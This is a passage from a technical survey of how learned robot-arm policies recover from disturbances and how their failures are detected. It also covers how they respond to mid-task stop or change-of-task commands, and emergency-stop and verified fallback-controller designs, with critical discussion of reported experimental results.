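In simulation, the learned recoveries raised success from 70% to 90% for moving a piece of bread between bins, from 51% to 83% for placing a box on a shelf, and from 38% to 57% when the shelf was cluttered. Reinforcement learning without the option to hand back control barely improved on the engineered steps, because the policy almost never reached the end of the task and so rarely received a reward.

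Some of the recoveries used the old controllers in new ways. If a collision had tilted the box in the gripper, the policy moved it deep into the shelf and started the normal placing step there, which pushed the box against the back wall and straightened it. In tests on a real arm, the researchers caused collisions by giving the robot the wrong shelf position, and it recovered in 14 of 15 attempts. Some attempts used a mustard bottle or a can, although the policy had trained only with a box.

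A correction in *ReCoVLA* is useful only if the VLA can finish the task from the repaired state. *RecoveryChaining* needs engineered steps that work reliably from at least some states, and it could not repair a severe tilt because its policy received no measurement of the box's orientation.

### More experience or more engineering

Roboticists disagree about whether enough data and practice will prepare robots for surprises or whether robots also need explicit models and engineered parts. *Science Robotics* published a debate on this question in 2025.

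Steady gains from relevant experience support the case for data. RePO-VLA's success under disturbance rose from 30% to 75% as its recovery data quadrupled, and RECAP removed a folding fault without a hand-written rule. Practice also reveals failures that designers overlook. The engineered controllers in *RecoveryChaining* did not account for the walls of the bread bin, so the gripper hit them when the bread lay near the edge. Training produced two solutions, turning the gripper or first pushing the bread away from the wall.

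Rare events are the main difficulty for this position. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 45% chance of occurring at least once in 600 practice attempts, and a single example teaches a policy little. Many robots sharing their data would encounter the failure more often, but some of those failures might injure someone. A programmer who foresees the failure can write a rule that applies the first time it happens.

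Engineering also makes learning more efficient. In *ReCoVLA*, the handwritten order of rewards added 18 points in simulation. *RecoveryChaining* used engineered controllers to finish the task, which let it learn from a reward so sparse that ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress. These results support adding engineered structure around a learned policy, but they are weaker evidence for replacing the policy, since the engineered controllers alone succeeded in only 38% to 70% of attempts.

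How well a robot recovers from a new failure depends much on how closely it resembles the failures the robot has practiced. A cup that slips and a cup that somebody knocks out of the gripper may both end up on the counter, so practice with one should help with the other. A cup that rolls under the dishwasher needs a different plan. Liufu and colleagues state that their method covers recovery from the families of failure in its data, not from arbitrary new ones. Engineered systems have a similar limit, because a force threshold detects a collision but not a cup that a person has taken away. A comparison of how the two approaches handle surprises would require testing both on failures that were absent from the training data and that the designers had not anticipated. None of these experiments did so.

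## Noticing failure and choosing a response (since 2024)

A cloned policy outputs only actions, and an action computed after an unfamiliar failure looks like any other. If the robot drops a cup on the way to the rack, the policy still produces a smooth chunk of movements towards the rack, and the joint positions in that chunk don't show that the gripper is empty.

A failure monitor computes a score while the task runs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Another part of the system then has to respond, for instance by stopping, going back a step or calling a person.

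### What a monitor can read

Joint and gripper readings are the easiest evidence of failure to obtain. If the fingers have closed further than the width of a cup, the gripper is not holding the cup. Shin and colleagues built a trigger that uses only these readings. It raises an alarm if any one of several signals crosses its threshold, such as an odd gripper width, a stalled arm or a movement that differs from the predicted one. Using more signals can also produce more false alarms. Three signals that each give a false alarm in 5% of good runs can together do so in up to 15%. Joint readings also cannot show that somebody has moved a cup the arm has not touched yet.

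A robot can use a vision-language model to search the camera images for the moved cup. Even a model that was not trained on failed attempts can detect whether a cup is standing in a rack. However, each check takes time, and the arm may hide the cup from the camera.

Some monitors use the policy's own uncertainty. For example, they may sample several action chunks from one observation and measure how much the chunks differ. However, the chunks also differ when several actions are equally good. The detector FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) relies on uncertainty and needs no recorded failures.

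A VLA also computes thousands of numbers between the image and the action, and these internal features can reveal more than the action does. *SAFE* (2025) reports that they contain information about success and failure that carries over between tasks. Its detector learns from successful and failed runs to estimate the likelihood of failure from these features. It was tested on tasks absent from its training, with three VLAs, in simulation and on real robots. *SAFE* reports a better trade-off between accuracy and detection time than the detectors it was compared with. VLA-Corrector's monitor also reads internal features, but it checks their changes against a prediction.

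The detector in *Imagining Recovery* needs only successful runs. At each policy call, it averages the features from eight samples and puts them on a common scale to get a vector $z$. With $\bar z$ as the average in successful runs and $\Sigma$ as the covariance, which describes how the features normally vary together, the score is

$$s = \sqrt{(z - \bar z)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \bar z)}.$$

The score is the Mahalanobis distance, so a shift of the same size raises it more in a feature that usually hardly varies than in one that always fluctuates.

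The detector raised no alarm in 1,500 undisturbed simulated runs with three VLAs, which the paper presents as an absence of false alarms. But judging by the success rates, 113 of those runs failed, and the detector missed every failure. This is probably because the score measures unfamiliarity, and a policy can also fail in states that look familiar, for instance by stacking a cube slightly off centre. The test for false alarms was also easy, because the calibration and test runs drew their starting scenes from overlapping sets.

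### Setting the threshold

An engineer can choose a threshold that limits false alarms without knowing anything about how the score works. The method is called conformal prediction, and *SAFE* uses it too. Suppose the engineer collects 99 successful runs and notes the highest score in each:

1. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
2. Take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
3. In later runs, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds it.

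If a later successful run resembles the first 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. More generally, for $n$ runs and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

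rounded up to a whole number. With fewer than 19 successful runs, that position lies beyond the end of the list for $\alpha = 5\%$, and no threshold taken from the data gives the guarantee.

The guarantee covers false alarms only. A monitor that produced random numbers could satisfy it while missing nearly every failure.

The guarantee also depends on the later runs resembling the earlier ones, and an unexpected event is by definition one that the earlier runs did not contain. Suppose the engineer collected the 99 runs in a quiet kitchen, and later somebody switches on a lamp, leans on the counter or nudges the cup by two centimetres. The robot may well finish the job anyway. In the simulated tests of *Imagining Recovery*, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 43.5% of disturbed episodes without help. These successful runs can still have unusual scores throughout, so the false-alarm rate may be far above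 5% in the runs for which the engineer installed the monitor. Adding disturbed but successful runs to the calibration set restores the guarantee for those disturbances, but it will probably also raise the threshold, so that the monitor misses more failures.

Like VLA-Corrector, the detector in *Imagining Recovery* requires several high scores in a row. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of scores from single policy calls. About one ordinary call in twenty exceeds this threshold, so the main rule requires three consecutive high scores. On the real arm, calls came 0.8 seconds apart. Even if every call after a shove scores high, the third comes 1.6 to 2.4 seconds after the shove, and until then the arm follows the policy's unreliable commands.

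### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with good error rates can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs, of which 40 would fail. A monitor that detects 95% of failures and gives false alarms in 5% of good runs produces these results:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 40 | 38 |
| Would succeed | 960 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 86 |

More than half of the 86 alarms stop a run that would have succeeded. If the policy failed 400 times, the same monitor would catch 380 of those failures and stop only 30 good runs. As the policy improves, a larger share of alarms are false, and a person who has to check each one may start to ignore them.

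Using the highest of the 99 scores as the threshold would lower the permitted false-alarm rate to 1%, or about 10 good runs in this example. The monitor would then detect fewer failures, and some of them later.

The harm from the 48 unnecessary alarms depends on how the robot responds. A one-second pause is almost harmless. If the response makes the arm drop the cup, the monitor spoils 48 good runs to catch 38 bad ones, some of which may still fail.

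### Steering towards an earlier prediction

Shin and colleagues use a response that changes only the policy's target. Their method, Back to the Familiar Future (B2FF), works with UD-VLA, a model that predicts a future camera image together with the actions that lead to it. After a shove, the model would have to predict that image from an unfamiliar view, so B2FF substitutes one that the model predicted earlier:

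1. Before the arm moves, the model predicts an image of the next stage from the starting view, then another from that image, until it has twelve.
2. When the trigger goes off, the program selects up to five of these images, from one stage earlier to four stages later.
3. A small network ranks them. It learned from up to 2,000 simulated recovery attempts which images lead to success after which kinds of failure.
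4. The policy uses the top-ranked image as its target for the next five action chunks.

In each of 480 simulated episodes, the test shifted the gripper, shifted an object or toppled an object once. UD-VLA alone succeeded in 56.3% of episodes and B2FF in 74.0%. Picking one of the candidate images at random averaged about 57%, so almost all of the gain came from choosing the right image.

For the 74.0% result, the program told B2FF exactly when the disturbance occurred. With its own trigger, B2FF succeeded in 64.4% of episodes, so imperfect detection cost more than half of the gain. The researchers also delayed the trigger on purpose in one of the four groups of tasks:

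| Trigger | Success |
|---|---|
| At the disturbance | 73.3% |
| 10 steps later | 65.8% |
| 20 steps later | 60.0% |
| 30 steps later | 61.7% |
| 40 steps later | 58.3% |
| No recovery | 58.3% |

Ten steps is a single action chunk, and after four chunks the method was no better than doing nothing.

False alarms seem to do little harm here, probably because the substituted image shows ordinary progress on the same task. In undisturbed episodes, success was 92.0% with the trigger running and 91.3% for UD-VLA alone.

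On a real arm, B2FF succeeded in 55 of 90 trials with a shifted gripper or object, more than UD-VLA alone. But it is very slow, taking 190 seconds to predict the images before the task starts and about 7.5 seconds for an ordinary call to the model. The images also show the kitchen as it was at the start, so if somebody moves the dishwasher rack afterwards, every target image still shows it in the old place.

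### Putting the scene back

Counterfactual realignment, the method in *Imagining Recovery*, moves the arm and sometimes the objects into a state from which the unchanged VLA can continue. After an alarm, the program searches its record for the latest usable moment before things went wrong. From that moment, it runs the VLA in a reconstruction of the scene, without moving the real arm. It builds the camera views from stored depth images and the arm's geometry. The run ends shortly before the gripper would touch anything, because geometry alone cannot predict contact.

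That end point becomes the state to restore. The program then uses the reconstruction to test which displaced objects affect the VLA's movement, starting with the smallest possible set. After these tests, the real arm puts those objects back, moves to the chosen pose and returns control to the VLA.

Disturbances in the main simulated test knocked the arm aside, opened the gripper mid-carry, moved the target by 12 centimetres or toppled it. Over 2,400 episodes, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from 43.5% to 88.2%, but the simulator placed the arm and the objects directly in their restored positions. The arm-only success rate, which accounts for failed grasps, is 81.9%.

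The lower figure is an estimate, not a count of completed runs. The researchers measured how often a simulated arm grasped each object in a separate set of 900 attempts. They weighted each successful episode by the chance that the arm could grasp every object it had to restore. A porcelain mug has a weight of 98% when upright and 64% when tipped over, while a tipped-over book has a weight of zero because it is too wide for the gripper. The weights account for failed grasps but not bad placements, so the true figure could be even lower.

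The tests on a real arm avoid this problem, because the robot carried out every repair itself. The success rate after a jolt to the arm rose from 9 to 17 of 20 attempts, and the rate after an operator moved all three objects on the table rose from 4 to 19 of 20. Over 100 pairs of trials, which also included changed instructions, the number that ended in a collision or emergency stop fell from 21 to 5.

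The rearrangement test was easier to handle than a real interruption. The controller froze the arm while the operator moved the objects, then observed the scene again before the policy continued. In a kitchen, the robot would get no warning that the scene was about to change. Planning a recovery also took a median of 9.7 seconds, and picking up and placing a single object took about 47 seconds, so anyone still using the counter could make the plan outdated before the arm finished.

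The method has a more basic problem with people because it treats a moved object as damage to repair. When the operator rearranged the table, the program usually moved the target object back. If someone has taken the cup off the counter to use it, a correct alarm could still lead to the wrong response.

### Learning when to go back

Instead of a fixed threshold, a second learned policy can decide whether an intervention is worth its cost. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a manager in simulation. Every five steps, it chooses among four options:

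| Option | What happens | Cost in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The policy continues | 0 |
| Retry | The arm returns to its best state in the last 15 steps | 0.1 |
| Repair | The arm returns to its best state without contact in the last 30 steps | 0.3 |
| Reset | The episode starts again | 0.5 |

Two scores determine which earlier state was best. One measures whether the arm is moving smoothly and as far as commanded. The other compares recent movement with 50 successful runs at the same stage of the task. The manager receives both scores, recent joint readings and recent actions, but no camera images.

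The reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, so turning a failure into a success adds 2. If we ignore the small time penalty, a retry is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than $0.1/2$, or 5 percentage points. The threshold is 15 points for a repair and 25 for a reset. The penalties for intervening therefore discourage unnecessary interventions without fixing a false-alarm rate in advance.

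In the disturbance test, random movements replaced the policy's actions for five steps, once per episode. On the long LIBERO tasks, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from 40.2% to 87.2%. The average gain across four policies ranged from 25.7 to 39.2 percentage points, depending on the group of tasks. Zhang and colleagues counted every reset as a failure, which makes the comparison fairer. They do not state how many episodes these rates are based on. They trained a separate manager for each task, with up to a million decisions, and did not test on a real robot.

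Without disturbances, the manager changed the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ by between −0.8 and +2.8 points, so unnecessary interventions did little net harm in these tasks. They could do more harm in other tasks because the gripper stays open while the arm goes back, so a false alarm while the robot is carrying the cup would make it drop the cup.

A late decision is also a problem, because a retry or repair can go back at most 30 steps. Once more than 30 steps have passed since a shove, neither can return to a state from before it, and a reset is the only option left. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method recovers poorly from severe or unfamiliar disturbances. Going back also moves only the arm. If a cup has rolled behind the toaster, the arm returns to a pose that was good earlier but no longer matches the scene.

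### A reasoning model that directs the skills

A robot that finds a cup behind a toaster needs a new plan. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) use a general vision-language model to make such plans. In their system, Pigey, the model chooses one short step at a time and assigns it either to conventional grasp-planning software or to an unchanged $\pi_{0.5}$. The vision-language model never controls the motors directly.

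After a planned grasp, Pigey checks the width of the gripper and an image from the wrist camera. An empty gripper counts as a failure even if the grasping software reported success. The model then looks at the scene again and retries once. After a second failure, it gives the step to $\pi_{0.5}$. The arm starts placing an object only after the check confirms that it is holding one.

The four recovery tasks on a real robot resemble interruptions in a home. Somebody moved a roll of tape while the arm was reaching for it, removed a container as the gripper touched it, dropped something onto the plate where a doll was meant to go, or moved a bowl after the arm had released the doll. Each system attempted each task five times. Pigey succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, $\pi_{0.5}$ alone in 2, and TiPToP, the grasp-planning system that Pigey builds on, in none. There were few trials, and the researchers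 designed the tasks to test these abilities, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

Pigey failed in 4 of 150 attempts across all 30 tasks. In two of those failures, the check wrongly reported success, so the robot stopped with the job unfinished. A missed failure may be worse than a false alarm, because nobody learns that help is needed. Galanti and colleagues also warn that a poor grasp can go unnoticed when the object is hidden from the camera, and cause errors in later steps.

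Choosing the wrong response is a separate source of error. In *FLARE*, success rose further when a person chose the reset skill. Pigey reduces this risk by observing the scene again after each step, and the structure of this loop seems to matter more than which model runs it. With nine different models or settings running the loop, average success on a set of altered LIBERO tasks ranged from 44.3% to 53.3%, compared with 12.8% for $\pi_{0.5}$ alone. Part of that gain comes from the conventional grasping and placing routines that Pigey could also use.

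Pigey detects most events late because its reasoning model receives new images only between steps, and a step assigned to $\pi_{0.5}$ can last 300 control steps. If someone takes the cup away just after such a step begins, the model receives no image of the change until the step ends. Pigey then has to wait for a remote computer to compute the next move. That delay may be acceptable when a cup is missing, but if the arm is moving towards a person, a certified fallback controller would have to take over long before the model responded.

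## Telling a moving robot to stop or change task (since 2025)

Most VLAs respond poorly when a user says "leave the cup, take the plate" while the arm is moving. This is despite the user telling the robot directly that something has gone wrong, which a monitor has to infer from images or joint readings.

This is partly because developers usually train them on demonstrations recorded separately for each task, with a single instruction per episode. The instruction then matters mainly at the start, when the arm could still go to either the cup or the plate. Once the gripper is above the cup, every recording with that view continues to the cup and none includes a command to take the plate, so a policy can predict the right action from the image and ignore the instruction.

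Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, measure how much the instruction $L$ matters in a state $s$ by

$$I(A; L \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid s, L),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the policy's action $A$. If one instruction sends the arm left and another, equally likely, sends it right, knowing the instruction removes one bit of uncertainty. If the arm goes left under both, the value is zero, and changing the instruction in that state has no effect.

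Three VLAs each succeeded in more than 90% of ordinary episodes on LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene. When researchers changed the instruction at various points during a task, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the new task in 40% of attempts, MolmoACT in 30% and OpenVLA-OFT in 25%.

### Later changes are harder

*DERAIL* (2026), a paper on changing instructions mid-task, shows that success depends strongly on when the instruction changes. In its LIBERO-Goal-Switch test, which covers all 90 ordered pairs of different tasks, the robot works on one task for a set number of steps, then receives the instruction for another and has 300 steps to complete it. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the new task in 90.0% of episodes when the change came at step 10, but in only 34.4% when it came at step 25, less than a second later.

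A second test uses the CALVIN simulator, with three coloured blocks to lift and a button to press. Each episode starts from a saved state with the arm already partway to one object, but the instruction names another. When the arm started 50–70% of the way to the first object, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 5.8% of 240 episodes.

Leftover plans do not explain these failures. In the LIBERO test, the program discarded the unexecuted part of the old action chunk and cleared any stored context when the instruction changed. In the CALVIN test, the policy never received the old instruction, only the new one, the current images and, for some models, the robot's joint readings.

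*DERAIL* calls the failure trajectory hijacking, meaning that the arm stays partly or wholly on the path of a task other than the requested one. In the clearest cases, the robot completes the wrong task. In CALVIN, this happened in 14.6% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures and 17.0% of $\pi_0$'s, but in only 1.3% of those of Fast-WAM, a world action model. In the other failures, the robot completed no task. Sometimes the arm drifted towards the old object, but the paper does not count these cases. Other failures may have happened only because the arm started from a pose that does not appear in any demonstration of the new task.

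### Why the arm carries on

The proposed cause is visual. In the demonstrations, a gripper close to a bowl almost always goes on to grasp it, so seeing a gripper near a bowl may be enough to prompt the grasp. The researchers tested this with OpenVLA-OFT by changing the instruction to "remain still", which the model had not trained on, while the arm was approaching a bowl. The robot lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. When they masked everything in the images except the robot and the bowl, it still lifted the bowl in 17 of 20.

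They then replaced the camera images with ones from the start of the episode, in which the gripper was far from the bowl. The arm kept moving but never lifted the bowl. This fits the explanation, but a policy with frozen images also lacks the visual feedback it needs for any grasp. They did not test frozen images with the original instruction, which would have separated the two effects.

Measurements inside $\pi_{0.5}$ suggest that the new instruction loses its influence in the part of the network that produces actions. The researchers compared the network's internal values under four instructions, early in the approach to a wine bottle and again when the gripper was close to it. Near the bottle, the differences in these values between instructions were still 90 to 95% of their earlier size in the part that processes language and images, but less than a fifth of their earlier size in the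 part that produces actions. The instruction therefore reaches the network but hardly changes the movement. The detailed tracing covered only eight states, so the finding may not hold in others.

### Training a policy to remain still

An obvious remedy is to teach the policy what "remain still" means. The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 100 recordings of a stationary arm, each 20 steps long and paired with that instruction. The arm's positions covered its normal working area. The researchers also included 50 ordinary demonstrations so that the model would not forget its tasks.

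In the test, the policy began one of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and received the instruction to remain still after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps. This gave 50 runs, with the following averages:

| Steps after the instruction | Distance travelled by the gripper | Distance from where it should have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.9 cm | 7.1 cm |
| 50 | 20.4 cm | 12.7 cm |
| 100 | 41.3 cm | 23.2 cm |

In all 50 runs, after a hundred steps (about five seconds), the gripper was more than 10 centimetres from where it should have stopped, which is too far to be a slight tremor.

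This test covered one model with a small amount of extra training. All the stationary recordings had an open gripper, and none showed an arm coming to rest after a movement. No runs began with "remain still", so it is unclear whether the policy had learned the instruction at all. More varied training might well give better results, but in this test the robot failed to obey the stop command in all 50 runs, even though stop commands had been added to its training data.

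Safe interruptibility does not cover this failure, because OpenVLA-OFT learned by imitation and had no reward to protect.

### Steering away from the old task

Even when the new instruction changes the action too little, it often changes it in the right direction. *DERAIL* exploits this with a method called counterfactual action steering, which needs no retraining:

1. For each task on a prepared list, the program measures the average distance $d$ from the gripper to the 30 nearest gripper positions in that task's demonstrations.
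2. It treats every task within 10 centimetres, other than the requested one, as a competitor.
3. From the same image, the policy computes an action for the new instruction and one for each competitor's instruction.
4. The program moves the first action further away from the others.

If $a_{\text{new}}$ is the action for the new instruction and $a_h$ the action for competitor $h$, the robot carries out

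$$a = a_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_h \frac{1}{d_h}\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_h).$$

Suppose the arm is reaching down for the cup when the user asks for the plate to its right. Write each action as two numbers, movement to the right and movement down. For the plate, the policy outputs $(0.2, 0.6)$, which is still mostly down. For the cup, it outputs $(0, 0.8)$. The gripper is 6 centimetres from the recorded cup positions, so with $\lambda = 0.03$ the weight is $0.03/0.06 = 0.5$, and the corrected action is

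$$(0.2, 0.6) + 0.5 \times (0.2, -0.2) = (0.3, 0.5).$$

The arm now moves 50% faster towards the plate and more slowly towards the cup. Its direction turns by about 12 degrees, close to the average of 10 degrees in successful LIBERO runs. The program applies the correction to every action while the gripper is near the old path, so small turns add up. At 2 centimetres the weight would be 1.5, but the program caps it at 0.6 to prevent violent movements. The program doesn't change the command that opens and closes the gripper.

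The table shows the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the new task:

| When the instruction changed | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, step 10 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| LIBERO, step 25 | 34.4% | 44.4% |
| CALVIN, early | 23.3% | 77.1% |
| CALVIN, middle | 5.8% | 54.6% |
| CALVIN, late | 0.8% | 14.2% |

On a real arm that had to switch between a red and a blue block, the correction raised $\pi_0$'s successes from 22 to 52 out of 80. In the middle CALVIN range, it raised $\pi_0$'s success rate from 6.7% to 45.4%. This improvement depended on the correction's direction. Reversing the correction reduced success to zero, and enlarging the original action instead reduced it to below 3%.

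The method needs a list of candidate tasks and recorded gripper positions for each. A developer can supply these for four tasks in a simulator, but not for everything a person might ask for in a kitchen. A simpler version steers away from only the previous instruction, with a fixed weight, and needs neither the list nor the recordings. With $\pi_0$ in the middle CALVIN range, the simpler version reached 35.4%. The full method also took about one and a half times as long to compute each chunk.

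The formula has no effect when the policy outputs the same action for the cup and the plate, because there is no difference to amplify. This may be one reason late changes still mostly fail. The tests score only the new task, so a robot that knocks over the cup on its way to the plate still counts as successful.

### Training for a change of task

Chen and colleagues supply the missing combinations of state and instruction as training data. Their program searches for states where the instruction has little influence on the action. It then picks a similar stage in a demonstration of another task, such as just before the grasp, and moves the arm there in a straight line, where the policy takes over and carries out the new task. Successful runs become training examples of switching tasks. In simulation, the policy then practises more task switches and trains on those that succeed.

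The whole procedure raised the success rate after a change of instruction by 10 to 11 percentage points on LIBERO-Goal. On a real arm in a mock kitchen, Chen and colleagues report 73% success, compared with 33% for a policy fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations. Their separate results for five kinds of change average 84% and 40%, so the 73% and 33% must come from a different selection. The gain is about 40 points either way. The separate results are all multiples of 20%, which is consistent with only five trials each.

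*DERAIL* also uses its correction to produce training data. Fine-tuning $\pi_{0.5}$ on successful corrected runs raised its success rate without correction from 23.3% to 57.1% in the early CALVIN range. Fine-tuning on the same number of successful uncorrected runs raised it only to 32.5%. The policy trained on corrected runs reached 23.8% in the middle range, which the fine-tuning did not include.

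Chen and colleagues also train for changes of task while the robot is carrying an object. On their real arm, the retrained policy redirected a bowl from the shelf to the sink in 80% of attempts, the same rate as the policy fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations. Both of those tasks used the bowl already in the gripper. If the user asks for the plate while the arm is holding the cup, the arm has to put the cup down first, and neither their method nor the correction in *DERAIL* includes a step for that. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchVLA*, train a policy to choose among three behaviours:

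- It carries on if the instruction has not changed.
- If the instruction has changed and the gripper is touching an object, it goes back the way it came.
- If the instruction has changed and the gripper is touching nothing, it moves to the usual starting pose of the new task.

The training needs no new demonstrations. In existing recordings, a vision-language model and the gripper signals are used to identify when the robot was touching something. The policy learns to go back by training on the recorded actions in reverse, so an arm that has lifted a cup learns to lower it again. The policy also receives the previous instruction and an estimate of whether the gripper was in contact, which a VLA that uses only current inputs does not have.

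In simulation, SwitchVLA succeeded in 93.5% of changes before contact, 50.9% during contact and 68.7% after the robot had finished handling the object. $\pi_0$ succeeded in 40.7%, 8.3% and 10.2%. These figures are not comparable with the results in *DERAIL*, because Li and colleagues count a drop as a failure even if the robot then completes the new task. Results vary greatly between tasks. In a separate test with a chain of tasks, the first change during contact succeeded every time in simulation.

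Going back is a sensible default when the arm has just lifted a cup. It cannot undo a poured drink, and it works only if the cup's original place is still free. It also keeps the arm moving after the user has spoken, which is wrong if the user wants it to stop.

### A stop on its own channel

*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats a stop as a command to the software that runs the policy. The system has two copies of the same model. One controls the robot while the other listens. When someone says "stop", the listening copy outputs a halt marker. An ordinary program recognises the marker, ends the first copy's action loop, and sends a final halt command to the robot.

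To teach the model to output the halt marker, Liu and colleagues inserted "Stop!" at random points into recordings of robot tasks and paired it with the marker as the correct answer. The model responded correctly to none of the stop commands in their test before this training and to all of them afterwards.

On a real humanoid, the system stopped in 30 of 30 trials and changed task in 28 of 30 (93.3%). In the two failures, the language model misclassified the new command as conversation, so the robot replied aloud and did not switch task. If the model made the same mistake with a stop command, the robot would reply and keep moving.

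Thirty successes are weak evidence for a safety function. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would still be

$$0.9^{30} \approx 4\%.$$

The trials therefore rule out a failure rate much above 10%, but a rate of 5% is still possible. It would take about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one stop in 1,000 fails. Liu and colleagues also do not report how long the robot took to stop, though its spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average. If it took that long to respond to a stop command, an arm moving at half a metre per second would travel more than a metre before stopping.

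Still, VITA-E removes the problem that made the "remain still" training fail. In that experiment, the same network received the word and the image of the gripper near the bowl, and it always output another movement. In VITA-E, once the halt marker appears, the program stops sending the policy's actions to the motors, whatever the image shows. But the model may not recognise the command if someone shouts over a running tap, or says "careful, the cat!" instead of "stop". A hardware emergency stop does not depend on that recognition.

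A stop command can have its own channel that bypasses the policy, because it means the same thing whatever the robot is doing. A change of task has to go through the policy. If a robot reaching for a cup is told to pick up a plate instead, the policy has to find the plate and pick it up. Halting first is not enough, because the gripper is still next to the cup when the new instruction arrives. VITA-E therefore reverses the arm's stored movements to return it to its initial pose, so that the new task begins from a pose much like those in the demonstrations. Reversing takes extra time, and it is safe only if nobody has moved into the arm's path in the meantime.

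## Emergency stops and fallback controllers

The designer of a hardware emergency stop has to choose how the robot stops. A method that works for an arm bolted to a counter can make a humanoid fall on someone.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table is based on two pages from Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms: *Stop Categories* and *Glossary*.

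| Category | Power | Movement of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its path |
| 1 | Goes off once the arm is still | The arm slows down along its path |
| 2 | Stays on | The arm slows down along its path and the motors stay ready |

A category 0 stop requires the least equipment to be working. Robot arms commonly have brakes that springs close when the current fails, so the arm stops even if its software has crashed. Universal Robots uses this category when the arm exceeds a safety limit or a safety-related part of the control system develops a fault. But because the joints brake independently, an arm with its gripper between the plates may swing into one of them.

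A category 1 stop avoids that swing, but only if the controller can still steer the arm. A category 2 stop is convenient when somebody pauses the arm to answer the door, because the motors are ready to continue. But *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules it out when there is danger. A machine's risk assessment determines which of the three categories it needs, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*.

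None of the categories determines what happens to the cup. A gripper with a self-locking gear holds it without power, whereas a suction gripper drops it soon after the pump stops. The engineer has to choose a gripper whose unpowered state is safe for the load.

### Balancing robots need power to stay up

A two-legged humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms). In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that a humanoid "can fall over and crush you" if it loses power.

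A rough calculation shows how hard it could hit. If the robot tips over like a stiff, uniform pole of length $L$ whose foot stays in place, its top reaches the ground at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.8 metres, that is about 7.3 metres per second. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.3 seconds, which is all the time a person beside the robot has to step away. A robot whose knees give way would fall differently.

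Leaving the power on doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a humanoid that halts and remains standing has made a category 2 stop, which wenglor rules out in an emergency. A category 1 stop is possible if the robot lowers itself into a position from which it cannot fall before losing power. The German company Neura Robotics has designed something similar for its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and collapses onto itself if it cannot. Mint gives no test results to support his description.

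A controlled collapse also depends on motors, sensors and software that may be faulty. If a learned policy keeps the robot upright, the safety of the stop depends partly on that policy. The designer of a bolted-down arm can avoid this dependence. Some companies therefore keep people away from the robots altogether. Agility's humanoids at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to Mint.

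### A verified controller in reserve

A person or a sensor usually triggers an emergency stop. A fallback controller can take over earlier and do more than stop, for example by backing a robot arm away from a person. Lui Sha described the classic arrangement, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts: a capable controller that engineers have been unable to verify, a simpler one that they have verified, and a program that switches between them.

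Before the robot runs, engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring it to safety. During the task, the arrangement works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The switching program calculates the worst state the robot could reach before the next check.
3. If that state lies inside the set, the robot carries out the command.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over at once, while the robot is still inside the set.

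Suppose the cup arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a person standing still. The fallback controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop from speed $v$. At worst, the policy accelerates the arm at the same rate. With a check every tenth of a second, the arm could cover 0.11 metres before the next check and reach 1.2 metres per second. It would then need another 0.36 metres to stop, so the fallback controller must take over before the distance falls below 0.47 metres.

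With one check per second, the arm could reach 3 metres per second between checks, and the required distance would grow to 4.25 metres. In a kitchen, the fallback controller would then control the arm almost all the time. The check has to run much faster than a large VLA, which is possible because it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

This Simplex switch differs from a failure monitor, which estimates whether the task is going wrong. The switch may take over while the arm is carrying the cup well, or stay off after the arm has dropped it. Within its stated assumptions, it must never miss a necessary takeover, so engineers design it for worst cases and accept many unnecessary takeovers.

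A simple fallback controller is easy to specify for an arm in free space, because it only has to brake. For a humanoid in mid-stride, it has to keep the robot from falling on ground with uncertain friction. Engineers may be able to prove recovery from far fewer states than those from which a learned policy usually recovers. Switching to the fallback while recovery is still guaranteed will therefore sometimes interrupt a policy that would probably have recovered on its own, but waiting longer loses the guarantee.

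Handing control back to the policy can also fail. If the policy resumes in the same place and proposes the same movement, the two controllers can alternate indefinitely without delivering the cup.

#### Learning when to take over

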